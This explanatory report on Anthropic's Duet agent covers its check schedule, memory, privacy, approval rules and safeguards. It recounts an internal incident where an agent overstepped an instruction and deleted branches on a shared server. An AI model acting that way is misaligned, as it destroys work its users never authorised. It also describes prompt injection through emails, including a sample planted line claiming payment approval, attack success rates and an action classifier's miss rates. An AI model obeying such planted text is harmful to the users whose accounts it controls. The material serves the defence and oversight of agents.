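The value of more frequent checks depends on how often something needs an answer within an hour. Checking every 30 minutes instead of every four hours adds 294 runs a week. If one such item arrives each week, the extra runs catch 0.75 more of them in time on average, which works out to 392 extra runs for each additional item caught. An owner who might lose a $410,000 contract would gladly pay for that, but most subscribers probably wouldn't. People who need an answer within the hour also tend to phone. A few hours' delay does little harm for messages that are due the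 same day or later, which make up most of Anthropic's sample brief.

For anything more urgent, an event trigger like the ones in ChatGPT would work better than frequent checks.

### What the user can change

Anthropic doesn't seem to have documented a setting for how often Duet writes or what it writes about. The Duet entry in Anthropic's release notes links only to the announcement, while the entry for Cowork's January launch also linked to a help article.

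Since July, Claude's settings have included optional break reminders and quiet hours. Both are older than Duet, and it isn't clear whether Duet holds back its messages during quiet hours. Subscribers who expect no messages during those hours should probably test this first.

The surest way to control what Duet writes about is to choose which apps to connect, since it can't write about information it can't access. But this is crude, because an owner who disconnects Slack to avoid messages about office chatter also won't be warned about a serious problem that employees discuss there. Turning off Duet's notifications on the phone is even cruder, because it silences every message, including the one about Jenn's deadline.

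Users can also tell Duet what to report, for example to mention an invoice only when it is more than a week overdue. Anthropic says that Duet starts with the memory and skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of task) that the user already has in Claude, so there are places to keep such a rule. There are no published measurements of how consistently Duet would apply it at later checks.

Duet has no simple setting for message frequency, so it has to work out from the user's reactions how much each message bothers them. It can only learn this by sending some messages the user didn't want.

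### Limits that Anthropic admits

Anthropic concedes that Duet might misread an email thread, and the mistake can be hard to see from the brief. If Northfield had first asked for 60 days to pay and later settled for 45, a summary based on the earlier email would look as convincing as a correct one. The summary is meant to save the owner from opening the thread, but the owner would find the mistake only by opening it.

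Anthropic also admits that Duet may misjudge urgency, which can mean sending a false alarm or failing to flag something urgent. Users notice false alarms immediately, but they may never find out about a miss or may blame it on something else, so their complaints will mostly be about messages Duet shouldn't have sent. If Anthropic relied on those complaints to improve Duet during the preview, Duet could end up sending fewer messages but missing more urgent matters.

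Because Duet checks accounts only periodically, it can find changes late, and it may never see a change that someone reverses between two checks. If a supplier opens a shared calendar at 9 a.m. and moves a delivery from Tuesday to Monday, then moves it back at 11, Duet finds nothing unusual at noon, even though the owner may have rearranged the staff in the meantime. Email is less vulnerable, since old messages usually stay in the inbox.

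TecStudio's *Claude Duet conecta apps de trabalho, mas às vezes erra o tom* (2026) describes another kind of error. In a trial by The Verge, Duet combined information from email, a calendar, Google Docs and Slack to suggest tasks, but its alerts sometimes struck the wrong tone. Tone matters because a user who can't yet judge Duet's accuracy has to rely partly on an alert's wording to decide whether to act immediately. One trial can't show how common the problem is.

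Anthropic also built Duet around work, and all five items in the sample brief concern the business. Giving personal errands a low priority seems reasonable for concert tickets, but it would be a serious fault if Duet did the same with a school's email asking a parent to pick up a sick child. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said how Duet handles such cases.

Owen (2026), in *What Claude Duet means for your workday*, advises subscribers to begin with low-stakes tasks and to keep checking how Duet sorts their items. Owen bases this on The Verge's launch report, not on personal use. The advice is sensible, but following it takes longer than it may seem. If an agent misses one important item in ten, and the misses are independent, it has a 4% chance of handling 30 important items without a miss. A user who receives three important items a day would need ten days to check 30, and would have to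 keep reading the whole inbox during that time.

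## What Duet knows about its user

An email's urgency often depends on facts that aren't in the email. Duet can look for them in Claude's memory, the user's skills, past chats and the connected apps. Correcting a mistake in one of these places doesn't correct it in the others.

### Memory

Claude's memory is a list of short files, one for each topic. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude writes and updates these files while it talks with the user, and that the user can also ask it to remember something. The files typically cover the user's role and projects, the people and places in their work and life, and how they like to communicate.

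Until 10 July 2026, Claude worked from a daily summary of the user's chats. Its memory can now update within hours, which helps an agent that checks accounts several times a day. If a café owner tells Claude at 9 a.m. that a supplier's deadline has moved, the new date can be in memory in time for a check at noon.

Duet uses this memory and adds to it, so a fact it picks up while preparing a presentation can affect a later brief. Since August, Cowork has also shared the memory when it runs in the cloud. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, doesn't share it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*.

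Users can read, edit or delete each file in Claude's settings, or tell Claude in a chat what to change. They can also pause memory, which keeps the files but stops Claude from using them or adding more. A reset permanently deletes every file, including the separate memories Claude keeps for projects.

As of November 2026, memory is on by default for the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. (Ultra is another plan for individuals, which Anthropic now lists among those in the Duet preview.) On Team and Enterprise, the organisation's owners decide whether members can have memory. If they allow it, memory is on by default in most organisations created since 31 October, but in older ones each member has to turn it on.

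By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity, but users can choose to include them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of letting Claude take a gluten allergy into account when it suggests recipes. Claude then shows a notice whenever it saves sensitive information, and removes that information if the user turns the setting off. It never stores government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

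These rules limit what Claude writes to memory, but Duet can get the same information elsewhere. If a clinic emails the owner to move an appointment, Duet can read the email through the Gmail connector without saving anything about the owner's health. Duet may therefore have access to health information even if a list of topics doesn't mention health.

### Past chats

Memory contains selected facts, while the chats contain everything the user and Claude wrote. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This takes less computation than reading the whole history at every check, but an old chat only helps if Duet searches for it.

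The search is on by default, and the "Search and reference chats" setting controls it for Duet as well. When Claude uses an old chat, it links to the original, so the user can check the source or delete the conversation.

Claude can't search incognito chats, which are temporary and left out of the user's history. It is also designed not to search chats in which it has used bank or investment accounts linked through Personal Finance, a feature Anthropic introduced in November. Turning off memory for a single chat doesn't stop Claude from finding that chat in a later search.

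If the owner deletes a memory about an old lease, the lease may therefore still turn up in a search of past chats. Deleting the chat doesn't remove any memory that Claude made from it.

### Skills

In October 2025, Anthropic introduced skills, which are saved instructions for particular kinds of task. In December, it added a directory of skills from partner companies. Claude normally sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the full instructions when a task seems to match. If the description is vague, Duet may handle an email without reading the instructions that apply.

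Memory grows as the user talks to Claude, but a skill usually stays the same until somebody changes it. This makes skills a better place for firm rules, though the user has to remember to update them. The Claude desktop app groups skills with connectors and plugins in a section called Customize.

### Live data from connected apps

Duet gets its most current information from the connected apps, which it reads for the morning brief, at each check and while it works on a task. Other people write much of this information. The user can see it in the original app and correct some of it there. For example, they can fix a wrong date in a calendar but not a mistake in a supplier's email.

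Disconnecting an app should stop Duet from reading it again. It probably doesn't erase what Duet has already written in a conversation or saved to memory, since even deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories saved from it.

### One email from a landlord

Suppose the café owner gets an email from a landlord at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 27 October. The landlord attaches a new lease for one of the cafés and asks the owner to look at it when there is time. The email contains no deadline. How soon Duet should mention it depends on what else Duet knows:

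| What Duet knows besides the email | What follows | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The owner has a document to read at some point | Mention it in a later brief, or not at all |
| A memory that the owner must renew by Friday 30 October | The owner has three days left | Put it near the top of Wednesday's brief |
| The same memory, and a skill saying that a lawyer reviews every lease and needs three working days | The lease has to reach the lawyer today | Write at the next check, with an email to the lawyer ready for approval |

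Duet would know from the skill alone whom to involve, but not that the matter was urgent. The skill and the memory together show that the real deadline is Tuesday rather than Friday, so Wednesday's brief would come too late.

The other two sources could change the answer again. If the owner told Claude in September that this café was going to close, Duet should draft a polite refusal and skip the lawyer. If the e-signature service Docusign, one of the connectors Anthropic advertises, shows that the owner signed the lease on Monday, the message is a false alarm.

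### One thread and its channels

Memory, skills and connected apps carry over from the ordinary Claude app, so Duet starts out knowing far more about someone who has discussed a business with Claude for a year than about someone who kept memory paused. But the memory reflects what people have chosen to ask Claude about. If an owner used Claude mainly for marketing ideas, the memory may include many topics but nothing about the business's leases.

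Users talk to Duet in one continuing thread. Vonk (2026), in *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own*, also describes channels, which are separate threads for different topics that share the same memory. Vonk hasn't been able to use Duet, so this description is second-hand. fig.blue's *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (2026), by someone who has used Duet, reports that Duet creates and manages channels itself and that channels can see and refer to one another.

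The same user says that each channel has its own access settings for code repositories, so Duet doesn't mix up code from different projects. The main thread has an overview of all the work but no detailed access. But some threads ran without being visible, and repository access sometimes failed to attach properly.

Facts from one channel can reach another even when files are restricted by channel. If the owner uses one channel to discuss dismissing a manager and another to write messages to the staff, a shared memory could bring that discussion into the messages. Anthropic has separate safeguards against leaks. Claude Tag reduces this risk by keeping separate notes for each channel, though Anthropic also lets it share some notes across the workspace. Such divisions matter less in a tool for one person, but that person may still write to people who shouldn't all know the same things.

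A thread that never ends also becomes too long for the model to read at once. In ordinary chats, Claude summarizes earlier messages as the conversation nears the length limit. If Duet does the same, it will need memory or a search to find any detail the summary omits. An owner who mentions an important exception to a rule should probably ask Duet to remember it.

### What Anthropic keeps and may use for training

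During the preview, Duet is available only on individual plans, so Anthropic's consumer rules apply, even though many of the intended users run businesses. A business owner could connect the payroll service Gusto and let Duet read employees' pay under those rules. Anthropic has separate terms for Team and Enterprise plans.

When a consumer deletes a conversation, it disappears from the chat history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Some organisations can have old memories deleted automatically after a set period, but Anthropic describes no such option for individual subscribers.

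A privacy setting controls whether Anthropic may train models on a consumer's chats, and the user can change it at any time. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, allowing training also extends the retention period to five years for new or resumed chats. The rule is easy to apply to a chat that is finished in an afternoon, but Duet's main thread resumes every day, so it isn't obvious when the five years would begin.

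A brief that summarizes a client's contract is a message in the user's conversation, but the contract reached Duet through a connector. The general rule for chats doesn't settle whether Anthropic treats the contract the same way. Subscribers who handle confidential documents can avoid this uncertainty by not allowing training.

In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic promises that for chats it may use, it will remove the link to the user's ID before anyone reviews them, limit access to a small number of staff, and filter or obscure sensitive data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* adds that models learn general patterns and don't store text like a database. This describes training in general and doesn't guarantee that a model could never reproduce a particular detail.

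In July 2026, Anthropic expanded its consumer privacy policy to explain what it shares with another company when a user connects that company's service, and what it receives in return.

### People who never agreed

Jenn, the job candidate in Anthropic's example, emailed a café company. She may not know that the owner uses Duet, and she had no chance to refuse before Duet read her email and put her other job offer into a brief.

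Duet can combine Jenn's email with the calendar, the company's chats and earlier correspondence, and keep the result. This goes further than the spam filtering email providers already do, or the risk people have always had to accept that a recipient might show a letter to an assistant. Memory can include the people in a user's work and life, so it might contain an entry about Jenn. The owner can read and delete that entry, but Jenn can't see it in her own settings.

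The default exclusion of sensitive topics may help Jenn less than it helps the owner. Anthropic's examples begin with "your health" and don't make clear whether Claude would also leave out a candidate's pregnancy. The owner can turn the setting on without Jenn's agreement. Removing the link to the owner's ID before training doesn't remove Jenn's name from the text, though Anthropic's filters might.

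According to Anthropic's documentation, the record of a Claude Tag session includes the messages Claude saw, who sent them, and data it retrieved from connected tools. Duet needs much the same material to do its work, though its records may differ. If Jenn doesn't get the job and asks the owner to delete her details, the owner would have to delete her email from Gmail and also check Duet's thread, its channels and the list of memories.

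In its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic says it takes steps to limit the effect on individuals when it gets training data from third-party sources. This commitment covers only training and doesn't give Jenn a say in whether Duet reads her email.

### When a memory is wrong

Suppose the landlord phones on Wednesday and extends the lease deadline to 30 November. If the owner doesn't tell Duet, its memory still has the old date, and Duet may send a false alarm on Friday. The opposite mistake is worse. If its memory has November when the real deadline is 30 October, Duet has a reason not to send an alert, and the owner may lose the lease without learning why.

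A wrong memory can also cause the same error repeatedly. An agent that misreads emails at random 5% of the time will get about one of a client's 20 emails wrong, but it may ignore all 20 if it remembers that an accountant handles the client and doesn't know that the accountant left in August. A trial period gives little protection, because the memory could have been correct throughout the trial.

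Because Duet writes to memory as well as reading it, it can save its own mistakes. If it misreads the Northfield contract and records the wrong payment terms, a later sales forecast could repeat the error even after the owner has signed the correct version. Anthropic points out that correcting one file improves every later conversation, but an error in the file affects them all too. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) presents shared memory between chat and Cowork as a new reason for users to review what Claude has stored, and Duet gives them more reason to do so.

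There is little evidence on how often outdated history causes false alarms, and none of it comes from Duet. OpenAI's warning about finished projects in Pulse and OpenClaw's ban on repeating old tasks both suggest that the problem occurs in real products, but neither gives a rate. History seems to help overall, as Tang and colleagues found, but the tests described earlier hardly covered records that were partly out of date.

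Duet can more safely remember facts that rarely change, such as who the landlord is. In Lucca's inbox, a sender's type, such as client or supplier, almost always stayed the same from one email to the next. But a deadline can change in a single phone call, so dates are safer in the calendar, where Duet can look them up each time.

Correcting a memory may not be enough in a continuing thread. Anthropic says a change the user requests in a chat applies to the "next conversation", but it isn't clear when that begins in Duet. The old date also remains in the earlier messages, where Duet could read it again. The owner should probably correct the file, state the new date in the thread, and then ask Duet when the lease has to be renewed.

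## What Duet does on its own and when it asks first

A wrong date in Duet's memory does little harm if it only leads to a needless message. It could do much more if Duet relied on it to sign a lease or pay a deposit. Anthropic therefore limits what Duet may do by itself, and its rules put actions into three groups:

| Without asking | Only with approval | Not even with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read the connected apps | Send a message, or at least a potentially sensitive one | Trade securities |
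| Draft emails, fill in forms, build presentations | Make a payment | Move money between bank accounts |
| Research and prepare for meetings | Sign a document | Get into someone else's account |
| | Delete something | |
| | Create an account | |

The left column comes from the examples on Anthropic's product page, and the other two from press reports of its rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026), Duet must show the prepared action and wait for consent (an approval request) before it sends a message, pays, signs or deletes. But according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), messages need approval only if they are potentially sensitive. If so, Duet may send routine messages without asking, which would explain why it proposes inspection dates to the county with no visible approval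 in the café example.

Pogorelec reports that payments and new accounts need approval every time. This suggests that one approval can sometimes cover several actions of other kinds. The same rules apply to Duet's background work. If Duet finds an unpaid bill overnight, it can prepare the payment but has to wait for the owner to approve it.

An outright ban protects users even from their own mistakes, since they can't approve a securities trade by tapping too quickly. But it also makes Duet less useful, because a café owner who needs to move $20,000 from savings to cover payroll has to do it personally. The ban may also be hard to apply in some cases. For example, a freelance bookkeeper works in clients' accounts all day, and it isn't clear whether Duet would count those as someone else's.

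### Paying for a health permit

Anthropic illustrates a payment from start to finish with the $640 health permit for the new café in Chicago:

1. **Preparation.** Duet works through its checklist for the opening, finds that the café needs a permit, and fills in the county's form.
2. **Request.** Duet shows the owner a card with the amount, the purpose and the payment service, Link. The card expires in 8 minutes. The owner can choose "Approve in Link" or "Not now".
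3. **Payment.** The owner approves, and the card changes to "Paid".
4. **Follow-up.** Duet identifies the inspection as the next step and reports that it has asked the county for a date.

The owner approves the payment through Link, not by typing "yes" in the conversation. According to Pogorelec, Duet's approval cards sit outside the model, so nothing Duet reads can answer one. If a county website contained the words "the owner has approved this payment", they would have no effect on the card.

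Anthropic doesn't explain the time limit. It presumably prevents an old request from going through after the price or the owner's plans have changed. But 8 minutes is short for an app meant to let people get on with other work. An owner interviewing a job candidate would probably miss the request, and Duet would have to ask again.

The card lets the owner check the amount and the purpose, but not whether Duet filled in the form correctly. If Duet had entered the address of the wrong café, the card would look the same. The example doesn't show the owner opening the form before paying.

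An email in the same example shows approval working better. The owner tells Duet to send the investor presentation to Elena at Harbor, the investment firm. Duet drafts the email, shows the owner the recipient, subject and text, and asks whether to send it from the owner. The draft also includes a link to the data room, which the owner hadn't mentioned. Elena may well need the link, but the data room contains the company's lease and list of shareholders, so the owner has good reason to check the draft before it goes out.

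### Virtual cards and hidden passwords

A virtual card is a card number that a payment service generates in place of the customer's real one, often for a single purchase. If a shop leaks a single-use number, a thief can't use it to buy anything else. Link generates virtual cards for Meta's Muse. Duet also pays through Link in Anthropic's example, but the example doesn't show whether the county receives a single-use number.

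Single-use virtual card numbers would be most helpful with unfamiliar sellers, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026) lists shopping for a business among Duet's jobs. But these numbers don't prevent a bad purchase. If Duet orders 500 cups when the owner wanted 50, the charge for 500 still goes through.

Duet also has to sign in to websites that have no connector. According to Pogorelec, the user types the password into a form inside the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it straight to Duet's cloud browser. The browser then enters it on the website without showing it to Duet. Anthropic plans to support the password manager 1Password, so users can approve a sign-in without typing anything.

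When a user sets up a connector for Gmail, for instance, Google issues a sign-in token, a code that proves the user has granted access. Duet requests an email without having the token, and a separate service adds it to the request. Anthropic uses the same design in Claude Managed Agents, a product for businesses that run their own agents.

Hiding passwords from Duet protects the user against theft, because a model might save anything it has read to memory or repeat it in a later message. However, once the browser has signed in, Duet can use the account without the password, so it can still make mistakes there.

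Anthropic also warns that criminals could imitate its password form. Genuine password requests appear only in Claude, during a sign-in the user has started. Duet may write first about almost anything else, but users should refuse any unexpected request for a password.

### Reading email with nobody present

Prompt injection is text in an email, file or web page meant to give an agent instructions. It can work because a language model receives everything as text, including the user's instructions and the email it is supposed to summarize. A person can usually tell a letter apart from their boss's orders, but a model has to learn this distinction and can fail to make it.

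The danger is greater when an agent works unattended. Someone who pastes a document into a chat has chosen it and sees what Claude does with it. Duet reads whatever strangers have sent since the last periodic check, possibly while the owner is asleep. The owner doesn't know which emails Duet has just read, and might not connect a strange draft in the morning with something that arrived overnight.

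Anthropic says Duet's defences come from its research on agents that use browsers. Its own testers and an outside firm have tried to break into Duet, and the company pays people who report security flaws. It doesn't appear to have published how often prompt injection succeeds against Duet. The nearest figures are for the models:

| Test | Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
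| Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 0% |
| Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Trajectory Labs' test, 72 scenarios | Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 with Anthropic's action check | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs' test, 72 scenarios | Recent Claude models without that check | 0.09% on average |
| Trajectory Labs' test, 72 scenarios | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check | 5.83% |

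The first three rows come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The others come from a test that Anthropic commissioned and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The test used Claude Code.

Duet's model, Opus 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Those tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic's products use. According to the card, though, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

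Attacks could still occasionally succeed even though the measured success rate was 0%. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times per model. If all 720 runs were independent, a success rate of 0.4% would still leave a 6% chance of seeing no successes. But repeated runs of one scenario may nearly always turn out the same way, which would make *n* closer to 72 and the results compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%.

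Small risks also add up in an inbox. If one hostile email in 1,000 succeeds, a user who receives one hostile email a week has a 5% chance of at least one success in a year, and a user who receives one a day has a 31% chance. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published how many such emails a typical business gets. But they show why Anthropic can't rely on the model alone, and why it matters that Duet needs approval for a payment even if something has misled it.

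### The check on actions

Before Duet acts, a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) checks whether the action fits what the user wants. It is separate from the model doing the work, which helps protect it from instructions hidden in web pages. Anthropic calls it the auto mode classifier and also uses it in Claude Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the user's own requests count as authorized, but anything else the agent decides to do needs the user's agreement. For example, "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction to fix it. The classifier that checks the agent's actions also ignores the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

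In tests on Claude Code, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. That is about 9 misses, so the true miss rate could easily be half or nearly double 17%. Both figures are for an earlier version and for programming work. There are apparently no published error rates for emails, invoices and contracts.

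The rule is also harder to apply to an agent that messages first. A programmer using Claude Code has always asked for something, and the classifier can compare each action with that request. When Duet decides to remind a customer about an unpaid invoice, there may be no request to compare it with. The owner's approval can take the place of a request, because it covers a specific reminder to a specific customer.

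Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which agents inside the company went too far. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server, the kind of damage people worry about with unattended agents. (A branch is a separate version of a program's code, where programmers often keep unfinished work.) An example adapted from the log shows how this can happen. A user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on their own computer. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern, and gives the command to delete them.

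This was a coding agent, but an owner could just as easily ask Duet to clean up an inbox. Duet would have to ask before deleting anything, but whether that helped would depend on how it asked. "Delete 1,840 emails?" gives the owner almost nothing to check, and a list of 1,840 subject lines is too long to read. If Duet grouped the emails by sender, the owner might notice that some were from the landlord. Anthropic doesn't seem to have described how Duet asks for approval of a large deletion.

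Opus 5.5 may need this protection less often than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits set for it. This description summarizes the company's own tests, which did not test Duet.

### The check on messages

Duet can also cause harm by sending accurate information to the wrong person. Anthropic therefore built another classifier for Duet, which checks outgoing messages for sensitive information. According to Pogorelec, the checks cover files that Duet uploads through its browser too. Anthropic combines the classifier with standing instructions to the model, which set different rules for different kinds of information:

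| Information | Rule |
|---|---|
| Passwords and other credentials, full card and bank account numbers, government ID numbers | Duet never shares it, even if the user asks |
| Other private information, such as health and financial details | Duet shares it only with the user's explicit consent |

An instruction to send something can count as consent to share it. If the owner writes "send the September payroll to our accountant", Duet may not need to ask before sharing those financial details. But if the landlord needs a bank account number to return a deposit, the owner has to send it personally.

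Only the user's consent counts, as with Duet's memory. If Jenn, the job candidate, mentions a medical appointment in an email, this rule lets the user tell Duet to forward the email to the other interviewers without her consent.

When the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and ask the user to approve the new version. This is probably fine for an email that mentions a health problem in passing. It could be a nuisance if the removed detail was the reason for writing, and a user who approves the new version quickly may not notice that the detail is missing.

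Anthropic says the checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages during the preview. It doesn't appear to have published a rate for either error.

### Do people read what they approve?

Approval keeps users in charge only if they consider what they are approving. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, where users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, according to Anthropic. In an earlier count, the figure was 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless and should be approved, so these figures don't prove that people approve without reading.

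Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The published numbers also show how often both were right or wrong:

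| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers' approval therefore added little to the classifier. Together they stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 17 if they had caught these at the same rate as the rest, but perhaps the same commands were hard for both.

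The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports the idea of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop paying attention to them. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

Duet's users will probably do better. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing at stake, while the café owner is spending the company's money. A request that reads "$640, county health permit" is also easier to understand than some computer commands. Duet should send far fewer requests than a coding agent, too. At five a day, it would take ten days to reach 50, though nobody seems to have tested whether fatigue builds up over days as it does within a session.

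Anthropic also compared real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups may have been doing different work and a model graded the harm. Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants people to use the classifier, so an independent study of either question would be useful.

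### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic agrees that approval fatigue is a serious problem for Duet. Pogorelec quotes the company as saying that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", and Anthropic plans to keep adjusting when Duet asks for approval. This may be why Duet apparently doesn't ask about every message. Meta made much the same argument for letting Muse do less sensitive tasks without repeated approval.

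Anthropic lets Claude do more without asking in its other products. On 22 October, the day after Duet's launch, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, Claude takes actions that the classifier rates as safe and looks for another way when the classifier blocks one. Duet uses the classifier too, but still asks the user about payments and other consequential actions. Anthropic likewise recommends that programmers personally review changes to important systems.

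Keeping approval for these actions makes sense even if the classifier is much better at spotting danger. The owner may have paid the county by phone yesterday or decided that morning not to open in Chicago. The classifier wouldn't have this information unless someone had told Claude, so it wouldn't flag a $640 payment. The owner would notice the problem immediately, but only if they read the request.

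It might help for Duet to ask about larger pieces of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of individual actions. Part of the difference may be that a plan contains more to disagree with, but people evidently don't approve plans automatically. Duet could ask once about all 27 refunds in the café's morning brief and list the customers and amounts so that the owner could review them together, although one careless tap would then send all 27.

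Users can also intervene before Duet asks for anything. Pogorelec reports that they can follow its progress in a task list and give it new instructions while it works. In its framework for trustworthy agents, Anthropic says the most direct way for users to control Claude is to decide what it can and can't do. This control doesn't depend on users paying attention when they approve an action. An owner who doesn't want help with payroll can leave the payroll service Gusto unconnected, so a hasty approval can't change anyone's pay through that connector.

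## Early users' reports and the dispute over assistants that message first

Anthropic's rules limit what Duet may do, but only its users can judge whether its messages are worth reading. Few users had written about Duet by early December 2026, and one of the more detailed reports barely discusses this.

### What early users report

That report appeared on fig.blue on 29 October, eight days after the launch. Its author, Nathan, has no affiliation with Anthropic and uses Duet mainly for programming, with GitHub repositories connected. Nathan had already seriously tried Muse, Dots and another agent, NanoClaw, and found Duet the first that "felt more useful than tedious".

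Nathan likes that Duet gives quick, short answers, even when it still has work to do in the background. It sometimes just reacts with an emoji. Muse did this too, but tended to give everything a thumbs-up. Most of all, Nathan likes that Duet keeps track of several projects at once. People who use many agents have to remember which one is doing what, and Nathan complains that some agent is always waiting for a decision. Duet is already replacing most of Nathan's other ways of working with AI, though Dots is better for spoken conversation.

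Nathan doesn't mention a morning brief or any message that Duet sent unprompted. His report is therefore good evidence that one programmer likes Duet for organizing work he has started, but almost no evidence about whether Duet sends unprompted messages at the right times. Nathan also thinks Duet may suit programmers like him better than it suits other people, some of whom might prefer Muse.

Every's *Vibe Check*, a series of reviews by a technology publication, calls Duet the first personal agent it would describe as "a pro tool", though with "the plumbing still unfinished". Nathan's complaints about hidden threads and failed repository access fit the remark about plumbing. But the verdict is on the whole app, so it may depend as much on the presentations and dashboards Duet makes as on its messages.

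Whether Duet messaged users unprompted came up at launch. The Stochastic Parrot's *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (2026), which an automated news-comparison site published on the evening of launch day in the US, mentions two hands-on reviews that considered whether an agent has to nudge its user to count as proactive. Reviewers would hardly have raised this if Duet had been messaging them all day. But since the reviews came out so early, the reviewers must have had access before the launch or used Duet for only a few hours. If Duet checks every four hours, it runs about two checks in a working day, so a quiet first day is weak evidence of anything. Duet did send alerts in The Verge's trial, though some struck the wrong tone.

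Anthropic has also quoted testers it chose, such as Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at the company, and Amin Ebrahimi, a restaurant owner. Ebrahimi is more like Anthropic's intended customer than Nathan is. But companies quote people who like their products, so these testimonials can't show how often Duet disappoints users.

No one seems to have published counts of Duet's useful messages, false alarms and misses. A reviewer could produce them by connecting a real inbox for a few weeks, reading every email, and noting what Duet should have reported.

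### What "always-on" means

Every's headline called Duet "always-on". Of the 15 outlets that The Stochastic Parrot compared, five reported that Duet checks accounts every few hours, and four reported that the checks use up the subscriber's allowance. None put the label, the interval and the allowance together in one passage, so a reader of any one article could easily be misled.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for companies that want to build their own agents with Claude, explains that the label describes what the user experiences and that such an agent is "not actually 'always on'". The agent is asleep most of the time and uses no tokens. When an event wakes it, it does some work, saves what it will need next time, and goes back to sleep. Duet fits this description. If it ran six five-minute checks a day, it would be awake for half an hour, or about 2% of the day.

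An agent can sleep that much and still react quickly if events wake it, but an agent that wakes only on a fixed schedule may notice a problem too late. Anthropic recommends that developers put every event on a list called the event inbox. An event might be a signal from another service, a scheduled time or the end of a background job. A separate program takes events from the list and starts the agent. The list prevents two events that arrive together from starting competing runs, and it preserves events if the software crashes.

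An agent that works from a list of incoming events could read an email within a minute of its arrival. Duet may use such a list internally, but as far as Anthropic has disclosed, it checks the user's accounts only on a timer. It therefore responds when its user writes to it, but finds messages from other people only at its next scheduled check.

The other labels need some translation as well:

| Label | What it suggests | What to expect from Duet |
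|---|---|---|
| Always-on | It notices everything immediately | It works at any hour with the user's devices off, but may not see an email for hours |
| Proactive | It writes often | It sends a brief every morning, and possibly nothing else that day |
| Self-starting | It finishes jobs nobody assigned | It prepares drafts, but needs approval for steps such as payments |
| Personal | It helps with the user's whole life | It helps mostly with work |

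Vonk describes Duet as an agent with a schedule, a memory and the judgment to decide whether something is worth a message, which is more accurate than how the headlines describe it.

"Always-on" would be a better fit for Muse, which checks email and documents about every 30 minutes according to DoNews' *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*.

Duet could check accounts more often as models get cheaper. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 costs 78% less than Opus 5 per solved task on one test of long coding jobs, and 40% less on typical work. For the same money, a 78% saving could shorten a four-hour interval to about 53 minutes, while a 40% saving could shorten it to 2 hours and 24 minutes. A quick look through an inbox is probably more like typical work than a long coding job.

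### The case for messaging first

People who want assistants to message first mainly argue that users don't know what to ask for, and that checking many apps takes too much attention. OpenAI made the first argument for Pulse, and Shao made it about Duet.

*A daily workflow with Claude Desktop* describes how its author once answered the wrong message first, having confused seeing a message with recording a decision about it. Now Claude goes through Slack and email every morning and lists the threads that need a reply, before the author can "burn twenty minutes on noise". Twenty minutes each working day would add up to an hour and 40 minutes a week.

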